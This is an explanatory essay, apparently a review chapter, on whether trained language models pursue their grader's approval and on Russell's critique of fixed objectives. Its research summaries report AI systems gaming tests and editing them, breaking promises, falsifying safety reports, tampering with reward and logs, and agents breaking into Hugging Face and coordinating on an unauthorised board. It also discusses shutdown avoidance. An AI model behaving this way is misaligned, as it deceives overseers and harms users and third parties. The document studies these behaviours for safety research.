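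A simplified version of Brown and Young's explanation shows how old values can block new ones. Suppose an agent's attraction to a red cross is the sum of the values it puts on red and on crosses. The probability p that it goes to the object depends on this sum, and is 50% when the sum is 0 and 95% when the sum is 3. Each training step raises both values in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a new agent and about 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.05, for an agent that already values crosses at 3. The experienced agent learns to value red only about a fifth as fast at first, because it already goes to the object for being a cross.

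Brown and Young used a model of this kind to predict agents' preferences from their training histories, and it predicted well even for types of history they hadn't used to fit it. What the agents learned was therefore largely predictable, but only from the whole sequence of training. The agents' task was choosing between coloured shapes, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to language models, which have different tasks and start with much more knowledge.

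### The same reward with different effects

In the maze experiments, developers could have avoided many surprises by rewarding the intended goal in more varied situations. Experiments with language models show that two models rewarded equally for the same behaviour can still behave differently in other situations.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, none of which the tests rewarded.

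MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, where the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The tests rewarded cheating in both cases, so the difference came from what cheating meant in context, as the persona account would predict.

The wording of the prompt may matter more than general statements about cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a study in which developers trained a model on documents that described cheating as acceptable. The documents did not prevent broader misbehaviour once the model learned to cheat.

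Even rewarding only correct answers can have unwanted effects. Also in 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues prompted a model to exploit tests, discarded every answer that did so, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers with the encouragement removed from the prompt. The model exploited tests more often afterwards. In the reasoning that led to the honest answers, it had discussed exploiting the tests more than usual, and it learned from that reasoning too. A grader that checks only the final answer can't detect such differences in reasoning.

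Khursheed and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which a model already trained to behave well is then trained with a bad reward. They trained copies of OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. Its rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained both the original model and these copies with rewards that conflicted with the constitution.

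In one experiment, models were rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Over 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82%. The character-trained models reached 60% in that time and had nearly caught up by 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following their constitution on other prompts slowed them further, but they still reached 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so that rule did not cause the delay.

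The models reasoned differently even when they gave similar answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary technical problem. The difference shows that the earlier training still affected the models after the reward had changed their behaviour, though stated reasoning may not reveal what causes an answer.

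Another experiment trained the models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new tasks that can't be solved honestly. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and monitoring systems caught fewer of their cheats. But they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by a grader that counts words like "grateful". Reward affected behaviour most on tasks like those used in training, while the effects of the constitution lasted longer on other tasks.

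### When behaviour follows the objective closely

Other experiments find that even a small change to the training objective can change behaviour predictably. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), a network had to identify a hidden answer. It could use tools that gave uncertain evidence, but each use reduced the final reward. The task was small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible policy.

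Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the answer is A and has a tool that is right 70% of the time. A single check can't change its best guess, because even if the tool points to B, the probability of A only falls to 63%. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore answer immediately. But if the tool pointed to B twice, the probability of A would fall to 42%, and the agent should switch to B. If each check reduces the reward by 1%, an agent willing to check twice can expect a reward of about 0.815, compared with 0.80 for answering immediately.

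When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the final result, the network's choices were closest to the best policy. When they rewarded immediate progress at each step, its choices were closest to those of an agent that looks one step ahead. They then varied γ, which in this experiment set how much later progress counted toward the reward for the present action. With γ at 0, the reward favoured looking one step ahead, and with γ at 1, it favoured the best policy. The network switched from the first behaviour to the second between 0.5 and 0.7, the same range in which the objective began to favour the best policy in most test situations. A small pretrained language model showed a similar difference between the two kinds of reward, including when the researchers reworded the tool descriptions.

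This is good evidence that training can adjust a policy quite precisely to an objective. But the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, so they offered little opportunity to detect a different goal in the network. Wu and colleagues also compared the network with only a few candidate policies and did not establish how it made its choices.

Training can also pass on mistakes in the objective. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. In some runs, the grader was another language model, which the researchers made strict to teach the small models not to guess.

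One of these judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. The student gave 12 such answers across the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of them. The researchers then tested the trained student on former capitals that it had known before training and that had not appeared in training. It refused to name 98% of them, but when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it named 94% correctly. In a version with a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers raised the share of refusals from 5% to 90%.

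The student often separated former from present-day capitals more sharply than its judge did. It refused to name most of the former capitals that the judge would have accepted, but still named nearly all present-day capitals, including many the judge would have rejected. Yue and Vance describe this as turning a difference of degree into a rule. The reward can explain this behavior. At the strictest setting, judges accepted 13% to 45% of the students' correct answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day ones. On average, answering earns more than the 0.5 reward for refusing only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%. A student that can't predict individual verdicts therefore earns the most by refusing every question about former states and answering every question about present-day ones.

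The judges' other mistakes had little effect on the student's answers to new questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer that followed no recognizable pattern, the student learned it for that question only. An error in the objective affected answers to new questions when the student could recognize the kind of question involved. Developers could easily miss such an effect, since the student's overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal.

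### Whether each training signal has its own effect

If networks pick up the regular features of their graders, different kinds of training may encourage different kinds of misbehaviour. One hypothesis about language models links the main training signals to familiar problems:

| Training signal | Misbehaviour it may encourage |
|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite |
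| Approval from people | Flattery |
| Automatic checks | Satisfying the check by any means that works |
| Approval from another model | Misleading claims that fool the judge |

There are well-known examples of each. Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife in 2023, and a version of GPT-4o became notorious for flattery. Automatic checks may explain why OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

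The hypothesis is plausible, but these cases weren't controlled comparisons, and most of the models had gone through several kinds of training. The categories also overlap, because an overconfident report can fool both a person and a model. The same model might flatter in one context and exploit a test in another. The hypothesis also covers only behaviour, not what motivates it.

The kind of loss also can't be the whole explanation. A model trained only to predict text may still learn to exploit tests if the text comes from another model that exploits them. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model went from cheating on automatic tests to behaviour that resembles human malice. A better test of the hypothesis would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with each of the four signals, then compare how they behave on new tasks.

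### What the objective determines

If we know only that developers rewarded a coding agent for passing tests, we can expect it to get better at passing similar tests and to learn any consistent mistakes in them. For instance, if the tests consistently reject a correct way of handling dates, the agent will probably stop handling dates that way, even in projects without those tests.

We can't tell from the reward alone whether the agent will cheat in other kinds of work, or what it will do the first time it can pass the tests without writing sound software. Both depend on which situations occurred in training, what the prompts said about cheating, and what the model had learned before. Developers can change an agent's learned goal without rewriting its reward function, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin in 2% of the levels. But they have to know which situations to include, and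 they can't tell from a rising training score which ones they have missed.

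## Evidence on whether language models pursue the grader's approval

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and rewrites the failing test instead. This is specification gaming, but it doesn't tell us why the agent did it. The agent may edit tests out of habit, because such edits earned reward in training. It may want the user to think it succeeded, or it may want the reward. We can only distinguish these explanations by its behaviour if the situation changes. For example, if the agent learned that its grader rejects any solution with an edited test, an agent that wanted reward would stop editing tests, while one acting out of habit might continue.

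Asking a model not to cheat doesn't show whether it cheats out of habit or a desire for reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that a model that gamed a task 80% of the time did so just as often after being told "Please do not cheat". When the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. A habit could persist despite these requests, but so could a desire for reward, since a request doesn't change what the scorer accepts.

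The model's written reasoning does not settle the question either. As Turner says in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a mention of reward is ambiguous, and a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

An early experiment looked for the most blatant case, in which a model changes its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, which progressed from flattery to more serious deception. They then gave it a task in which it could rewrite its reward function, which no earlier task had rewarded. The model occasionally did so, which showed that gaming can spread from mild forms to tampering. Turner cites the experiment in support of his prediction. But the model tampered in only a tiny share of attempts, even after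 training designed to encourage gaming. Models have since had far more reinforcement learning, so the low rate is weak evidence about current ones.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model pursues its grader's approval, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research used this idea to measure reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward without thinking about graders doesn't count. The grader can be the one used in training, the one that marks a later test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

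The simplest approach would be to tell the model in its prompt what the grader wants, but the model might not believe it or might recognize that it is being tested. In one of the researchers' examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code to suit the user.

The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the model. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where some claim about the grader is true. They then trained the model to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond. Otherwise the model could have imitated the models in the documents, and its behaviour would not have been evidence of its own interest in graders.

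Most of the beliefs concerned minor style choices in the programming language Python. For example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop, and either usually works. If a model switches to comprehensions after learning that the grader favors them, it isn't switching to make its code correct.

At first the researchers gave each model a belief about only one party, and this failed. After training one model to please OpenAI's leadership, they gave it documents about an invented European regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help its users may adopt a style that graders reward because it infers that users like that style too.

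To rule this out, the researchers set the grader against someone else. They trained two copies of a model:

- Copy A learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops.
- Copy B learns that the grader rewards for-loops and that users prefer comprehensions.

Copy A will write more comprehensions than copy B if the model follows the grader, and fewer if it follows users. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users, to keep the amount of text about each equal.

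The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(B / (1 − B))

A and B are the shares of each copy's answers that contain comprehensions. A gap of zero means that the two parties have equal influence, and a positive gap means that the grader has more. The researchers use log-odds because percentage points are misleading near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 99%, also nine points, multiplies them by 11.

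### Testing the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known aims before applying it to models whose aims they didn't know. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For instance, the version trained to please graders used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader liked them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed.

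The method did less well with the version trained to please users. On the other three sets of tasks, that version leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and the user conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, saying that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders and the training had not fully overcome this. The new version had moved toward users compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a single gap may not identify whom a model is trying to please. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because both versions learn from the same documents.

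### What changed during o3's training

The main results come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025. The researchers examined four checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training.

For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three choices of style, six pairings of four parties, and both directions of conflict. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which they included because a coding model has little reason to care about it. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's advantage over each other party grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

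The grader's advantage over users grew most clearly on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. It probably shrank on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, and the researchers don't know why.

Choosing a for-loop to please a grader does no harm, so they also tested honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool. To get access to the tool, the copy had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

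| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, ln(0.87 / 0.13) is 1.90 and ln(0.09 / 0.91) is −2.31, a difference of about 4.2. Its odds of breaking its promise were therefore about 68 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. For the early checkpoint, they were only about twice as high.

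The late checkpoint already broke promises at about the same rate before it learned from any of the documents, so the ones that praised finishing did not teach it to do so. The main change was in the other copy, which became honest even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who tested only that copy would see a model that nearly always keeps its word, and could not tell that its honesty depended on a belief about grading. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying safety reports.

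The most serious alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint recalled the documents better. Its reasoning mentioned their claims more often than the early checkpoint's did. The early checkpoint may have been just as inclined to pursue graders' approval but seldom recalled what it had learned about them. In that case, better recall alone would widen the grader's advantage and leave the other gaps near zero, which is roughly what happened.

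Højmark and colleagues checked in two ways whether memory of the documents explained the increase in the grader's advantage. When they asked the checkpoints directly about the documents, all four answered about equally well. They also recalculated the style results using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference, and the grader's advantage still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison depends on a few unusual cases. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though it could explain some of it.

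A separate comparison, independent of o3, used two open models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests. Both models learned to edit the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the model had learned something broader than that behavior. However, the figures come from one choice of style on one set of tasks, and in the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the training had affected Kimi less strongly.

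The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and nobody outside the companies can use the checkpoints. The results are evidence about what reinforcement learning for ability does when nothing counteracts it. The released version of o3 also had safety training.

### Thinking about the grader

A few months earlier, in March 2026, two members of the same team had described in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* how o3's reasoning changed over the same stretch of training. A language model metagames when it reasons about grading or monitoring that isn't part of the situation in its prompt. For example, one checkpoint had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It considered lying, then reasoned about whether a hidden evaluation would compare the copy with the original answers.

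Such reasoning became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In some tests it increased even though the model's reasoning had not become longer. The model also began to search its files for a grader.

A model can think about a grader without trying to win its approval. A student may wonder what an examiner means by an ambiguous question only in order to answer it, and a language model often has to guess what the author of a prompt meant. In the test with the safety board, the model reasoned more and more about reward and oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. The experiments with two copies are better evidence because they measure whether a belief about the grader changes what the model does.

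Safety training had mixed effects on this reasoning:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Keeping logs that reveal a violation | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the test with the logs, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model came to prefer honest records or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Anthropic has reported signs that models have such thoughts without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable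 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The OpenAI researchers found no sign of a malicious persona in o3, whereas the model MacDiarmid and colleagues studied became broadly hostile after it learned to cheat. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during this part of o3's training. A model can apparently become preoccupied with its grader without first developing a malicious persona or frequently succeeding at reward hacking.

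This evidence doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake, because a schemer, which seeks approval as a means to another goal, would think about the grader too. Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to count both kinds of model. Redwood Research's honest test, which gives a model control of its own reward, is meant to separate them. But the test works only if the model believes the developers, and these checkpoints tended to treat any mention of grading as a possible trick.

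### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI to find out what the agents had been trying to do. They worked there for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

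According to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research (2026), the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident found a way to cheat on the entire test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept what they had done, and even tried to tamper with logs, which suggests they were not just after the answers. METR's view, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, is that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked.

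A fixed habit can't explain this incident, because the agents kept changing their approach while working toward the same result, a favourable verdict from the scorer. That makes it stronger evidence of pursuing the grader's approval than hardcoding an answer in a single step would be.

It still doesn't establish that the agents valued the score for its own sake. An agent told to do well on a test may treat the score as its instructions, and a schemer might want a high score to be deployed. The agents' cooperation is also ambiguous. About 1,200 of them shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and each could have been using it to help the others or just to collect what the others had learned. Investigators also have to infer motives from records that may be unreliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

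The agents didn't all behave alike, either. About 700 took part in the attack, but the version of the report posted on LessWrong quotes one that refused because it considered another agent's actions malicious. Training had therefore not made every one of these agents pursue the score by any available means.

### Habits and flexible pursuit

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. But most people don't use language models for tests, and some programmers who work with Sol every day say it hardly ever cheats on their own projects. They often ask it to discuss a program's design, a task with no hidden answer to find or scorer to fool. A model that pursued reward everywhere would look for a scorer even in these discussions, which would make it almost useless, and companies would not pay for it.

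These critics accept that reinforcement learning has side effects in ordinary use, but they think most of them are reflexes, or fixed responses that earned reward in training, rather than flexible pursuit, in which a model adjusts its actions to reach the same result when circumstances change.

Stock phrases are a good example of a reflex. Many models overuse certain phrases, perhaps because a model that judged their answers in training gave higher scores to answers containing them. A user can explain that a phrase annoys her, and the model may agree, describe exactly what is wrong with it, and then use it again. If the model were flexibly seeking her approval, or the approval of a judge that took her reaction into account, it would have changed its style. Similarly, a coding agent could learn to type a command that disabled the tests on its training machines, and keep typing it on machines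 where it does nothing. That would be irritating, but an agent with only this reflex could not plan an attack on another company.

On this view, models learn to pursue a score in situations that look graded, such as a well-defined task with an automatic check and nobody to talk to. In other situations, they use the same skills more sensibly. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task with either a program that returns a score after each attempt or the scoring criteria presented as a description of what the user wants. In informal trials, the running score has led models to exploit gaps in the criteria, while the description has produced work closer to what the user had in mind. This evidence is anecdotal, but a proper experiment would be easy to run.

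Researchers who study reward-seeking reply that nobody claims models do this all the time. They say that programmers regularly catch models gaming tests in everyday coding, and other users report the same problem on long, unattended jobs. They also cite the experiments with two copies as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

That last point is strong because the researchers invented the grader's preferences after reinforcement learning had ended, and reversed them between the copies. A reflex for writing comprehensions could not make one copy write more of them and the other fewer. At most, the model could have a general habit of doing whatever it remembers graders liking, which is already close to what the researchers mean by reward-seeking.

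The critics accept this result for situations that resemble tests, and Højmark and colleagues say a model may seek reward in some contexts and not in others. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how many contexts are affected. The increase in o3 was especially clear on short requests that did not mention a grader, such as one for a function that picks out the names beginning with A, which suggests that the behavior extends beyond obvious exams. However, these requests resemble exercises from a programming course, and the model may have treated them that way.

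Evidence from actual use is limited. OpenAI's researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in another sample. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down and the researchers' filters caught. Good behaviour in use is also hard to interpret, because developers often train models against detailed rubrics that reward careful, helpful work. A model that pursued approval under those rubrics would behave much like one that aimed to help.

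### How Turner's predictions have fared

The evidence does not meet Turner's own conditions for being proved wrong, which are that a system chooses reward over the task, does so across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal. When o3 broke its promise, it did so to finish the task, and it did not interfere with the grader. Either style of Python would have solved the programming problems, so the model did not have to choose between reward and the task. Højmark and colleagues give one example that comes closer to choosing reward over the task. A user asks for an odd number, a note attached to the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint gives an even one. But the model was still trying to satisfy the grader, not interfere with it.

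The Hugging Face agents tried to interfere with how their work was scored. However, they did so in one test, not repeatedly across many tasks, and it isn't clear whether ordinary reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. An evaluation score also differs from the signal that updates a network, although an agent may not distinguish between them.

The results are harder to reconcile with Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary interest. In the late o3 checkpoint, the model's belief about the grader largely determined whether it kept a promise, even when its developers wanted the opposite. The grader's influence also grew during reinforcement learning, as Carlsmith and Mallen would expect. But pretraining had already exposed every checkpoint to text about AI systems and reward, so the results can't show whether reinforcement learning alone can produce an interest in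 reward, which was Turner's other question.

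## What the objection leaves of the critique of fixed objectives

Russell's first premise is false for any network that doesn't pursue its training objective. Two of his conclusions might still be true: that AI systems will damage things their objectives leave out, and that they will resist correction.

### Harm that needs no goal in the network

If the reward is wrong, training can cause some of this damage by finding a policy that scores very well on that reward, whether or not the policy aims at reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a small error in the reward can be enough.

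They study the error of rewarding a means as if it were an end. In their main example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. When it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching a preparatory state, where it gets a reward of −1. From there it can reach the goal, which gives a large reward, and then it returns to the common state.

Suppose the chance of leaving is 1 in 100 and the goal is worth 1,000. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the designers then mistakenly give the preparatory state a reward of 50. An agent that stays there forever scores 50 per step, while a full round earns about 10.3 per step. The policy with the highest score therefore never reaches the goal. By the designers' true standard, it earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. Any reward for the preparatory state above about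 10, which is 1% of the goal's value, would have the same effect.

Learning a reward from human choices can produce this error, because people choose options partly for what they lead to. Someone who eats vegetables for her health may dislike the taste, but an assistant could infer from her choices that she enjoys them. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward reached the top rung of a ladder it had to climb to finish the level, then stayed there.

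The same error could make an agent avoid shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down and the learned reward gives it credit for steps toward shutdown, the agent may score best by repeating those steps and never shutting down.

The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the preparatory ones are easy. Designers can also use a method that Russell and two colleagues published in 1999 to reward intermediate steps without changing the best policy. The argument works only if training finds a policy close to the best one.

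### If the network pursues another fixed goal

In unfamiliar situations, the outcome depends on what the network has learned. If it has learned a fixed goal of its own, Russell's reasoning about extreme values and off switches applies to that goal. To conclude that the network is dangerous, we also have to assume that it can pursue the goal competently outside training and that the goal conflicts with something people value. The CoinRun agent's goal of running to the right, for example, would harm nobody.

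Resistance to correction also depends on how far into the future the goal extends. A robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee by noon has a reason to resist being switched off before noon, but not afterwards.

Pessimists argue that making AI safe is harder if the objection to Russell is right. On his account, developers only have to specify an objective that is safe to pursue. If he is wrong about trained networks, developers also have to get the network to adopt that objective. For example, if they have a 20% chance of specifying a safe objective and a 50% chance of instilling whatever they specify, their chance of doing both is 10%.

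This calculation leaves out the possibility that a network fails to adopt a bad objective and learns a better goal. If the chance of instilling the objective is the same whether or not it is safe, then:

chance of a safe goal = a × s + (1 − a) × q

Here s is the chance that the specified objective is safe, a is the chance that the network adopts it, and q is the chance that a different learned goal is safe. If s is 20% and a is 50%, the overall chance of a safe goal is 12.5% when q is 5%, but 30% when q is 40%. The objection therefore makes the outlook worse only if q is lower than s.

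Nobody has a good estimate of q. It could be high, because a learned goal has to produce behaviour people approve of in a wide range of ordinary situations, and so may include much of what they care about. But a goal of looking good to the grader would also produce that behaviour. Turner's approach to alignment depends on q being fairly high.

### If the network has many motives

The argument for extreme outcomes works best when a single quantity determines every choice, as the harvest does in the earlier example of dividing water. A network might instead have separate motives for growing crops, avoiding complaints and following past practice, each active in different contexts. Such a network would have no overall score to maximize, so it might not push anything to an extreme. If its motives concerned only the current request, it would also have little reason to keep itself running afterwards.

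Russell's defenders could reply that a more capable agent would combine its motives into one consistent set of preferences, because inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues challenge this reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

A common argument for consistency is that an agent that can't rank some of its options can be led into a series of trades that leaves it worse off. For example, an agent might be unable to rank a holiday in Oslo against one in Rome, whether or not Rome includes free breakfast. It starts with Rome and breakfast, swaps that for Oslo, and then swaps Oslo for Rome without breakfast, so it has lost the breakfast and gained nothing. But the agent could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It would then keep Oslo without having to decide whether Oslo is better than Rome.

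Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that exact maximization is computationally intractable for many utility functions, so even a very capable agent might not attempt it. They conclude that neither rationality nor practical necessity forces an advanced AI to maximize a single utility function. Their conclusion removes one reason to expect an AI that does so. Training could still produce one, since it may strengthen general goals more than narrow motives, as Mallen argues.

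Having different goals in different contexts isn't enough to make an agent safe. Suppose an assistant gets an average reward of 0.9 on easy requests and 0.5 on hard ones, and maximizes its total reward across all requests. It then has an incentive to persuade users to ask for easy things, and to avoid being switched off, since it would get no reward after that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that ranks outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but has no preference between one sequence and another. They say it remains unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

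Today's networks may have many motives without having this safeguard, and they can still neglect what their training left out. A coding agent with a motive to pass tests may ignore faults the tests don't catch, and if many companies use it, the damage could add up. To predict the catastrophe Russell fears, we also have to assume that something unites the motives, or that a harmful one takes over in situations where the agent has a lot of power. Resistance to shutdown requires less, because one motive could be enough if it was active when someone tried to switch the agent off and the agent understood what that would do.

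### If the only goals belong to a persona

A persona that a network learns from human text may have many values that nobody specified. If a farmer asks an assistant to raise her harvest, a decent persona would understand that she doesn't want the river drained, and would care about that too. Russell's argument about omitted values then holds only if the persona lacks those values or stops acting on them.

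This could happen if training makes a worse character more likely, as when researchers trained models on insecure code. Heavy reinforcement learning might also teach the network to follow instructions literally, even when the character would have done something else. The instruction would then act much like one of Russell's fixed objectives, but it would come from the user, not the training algorithm.

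The persona might also resist correction, as characters in its position often do, but only if training selects such a character or fails to remove it. To prevent the resistance, a developer would have to change the character, and writing a more complete reward function might not help.

An assistant that interprets "raise my harvest" by considering what the farmer probably wants already does informally what Russell wants machines to do by design.

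### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Russell's remedy is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine has to maximize this reward, so it must learn what the person wants. It starts with probabilities for what she might want and updates them as it observes her choices, requests and corrections.

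Russell illustrates the effect on the off switch with a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman named Alice. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books the hotel without asking, the expected value is 10. If it lets Alice stop it, she will allow the booking only when the value is positive. There is a 60% chance of that, and the average value is then 30, so deferring to her has an expected value of 18. The robot prefers to leave her in control because she knows what the booking is worth to her and it doesn't.

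A written objective can also count as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, considers a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests the robot on dirt and grass, without considering that it might meet lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through the lava.

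The researchers instead have the robot ask which true goals could have led the designer to choose this reward. The model assumes that:

probability of choosing a stated reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the designer's test environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Since there was no lava in the test environment, a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would have been equally likely to write this reward. The robot should therefore remain unsure whether the designer minds lava.

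Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth 10, 0 or −10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximizes expected reward will still take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best result under the worst plausible goal. In simple tests this reliably kept it out of the lava, though less reliably when it used a program to classify the terrain first. The same caution would make it avoid something unfamiliar but good, such as a pot of gold.

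Inverse reward design starts from the same ambiguity as Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, but its robot keeps track of the many goals that fit its training instead of settling on one. The robot can do this only because its designers wrote a planner that stores possible goals and uses them to compare routes. The paper opens by claiming that "Autonomous agents optimize the reward function we give them", which Russell's critics deny is true of trained networks. It therefore explains what a planner should do with a stated reward, but not how to get gradient descent to produce such a planner.

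### Whether a trained network would be uncertain

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes a network trained to play an assistance game in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. Each correct change to the blocks earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1, no matter who makes it.

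Under ordinary model-free training, the assistant learned to build little or nothing because most of its early attempts were wrong. The best of several improved versions built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. Its network produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of future reward
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
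- a prediction of what the person will do next

A search like AlphaZero's uses these outputs to compare actions, and training moves the network's action probabilities toward the search's choices. When working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

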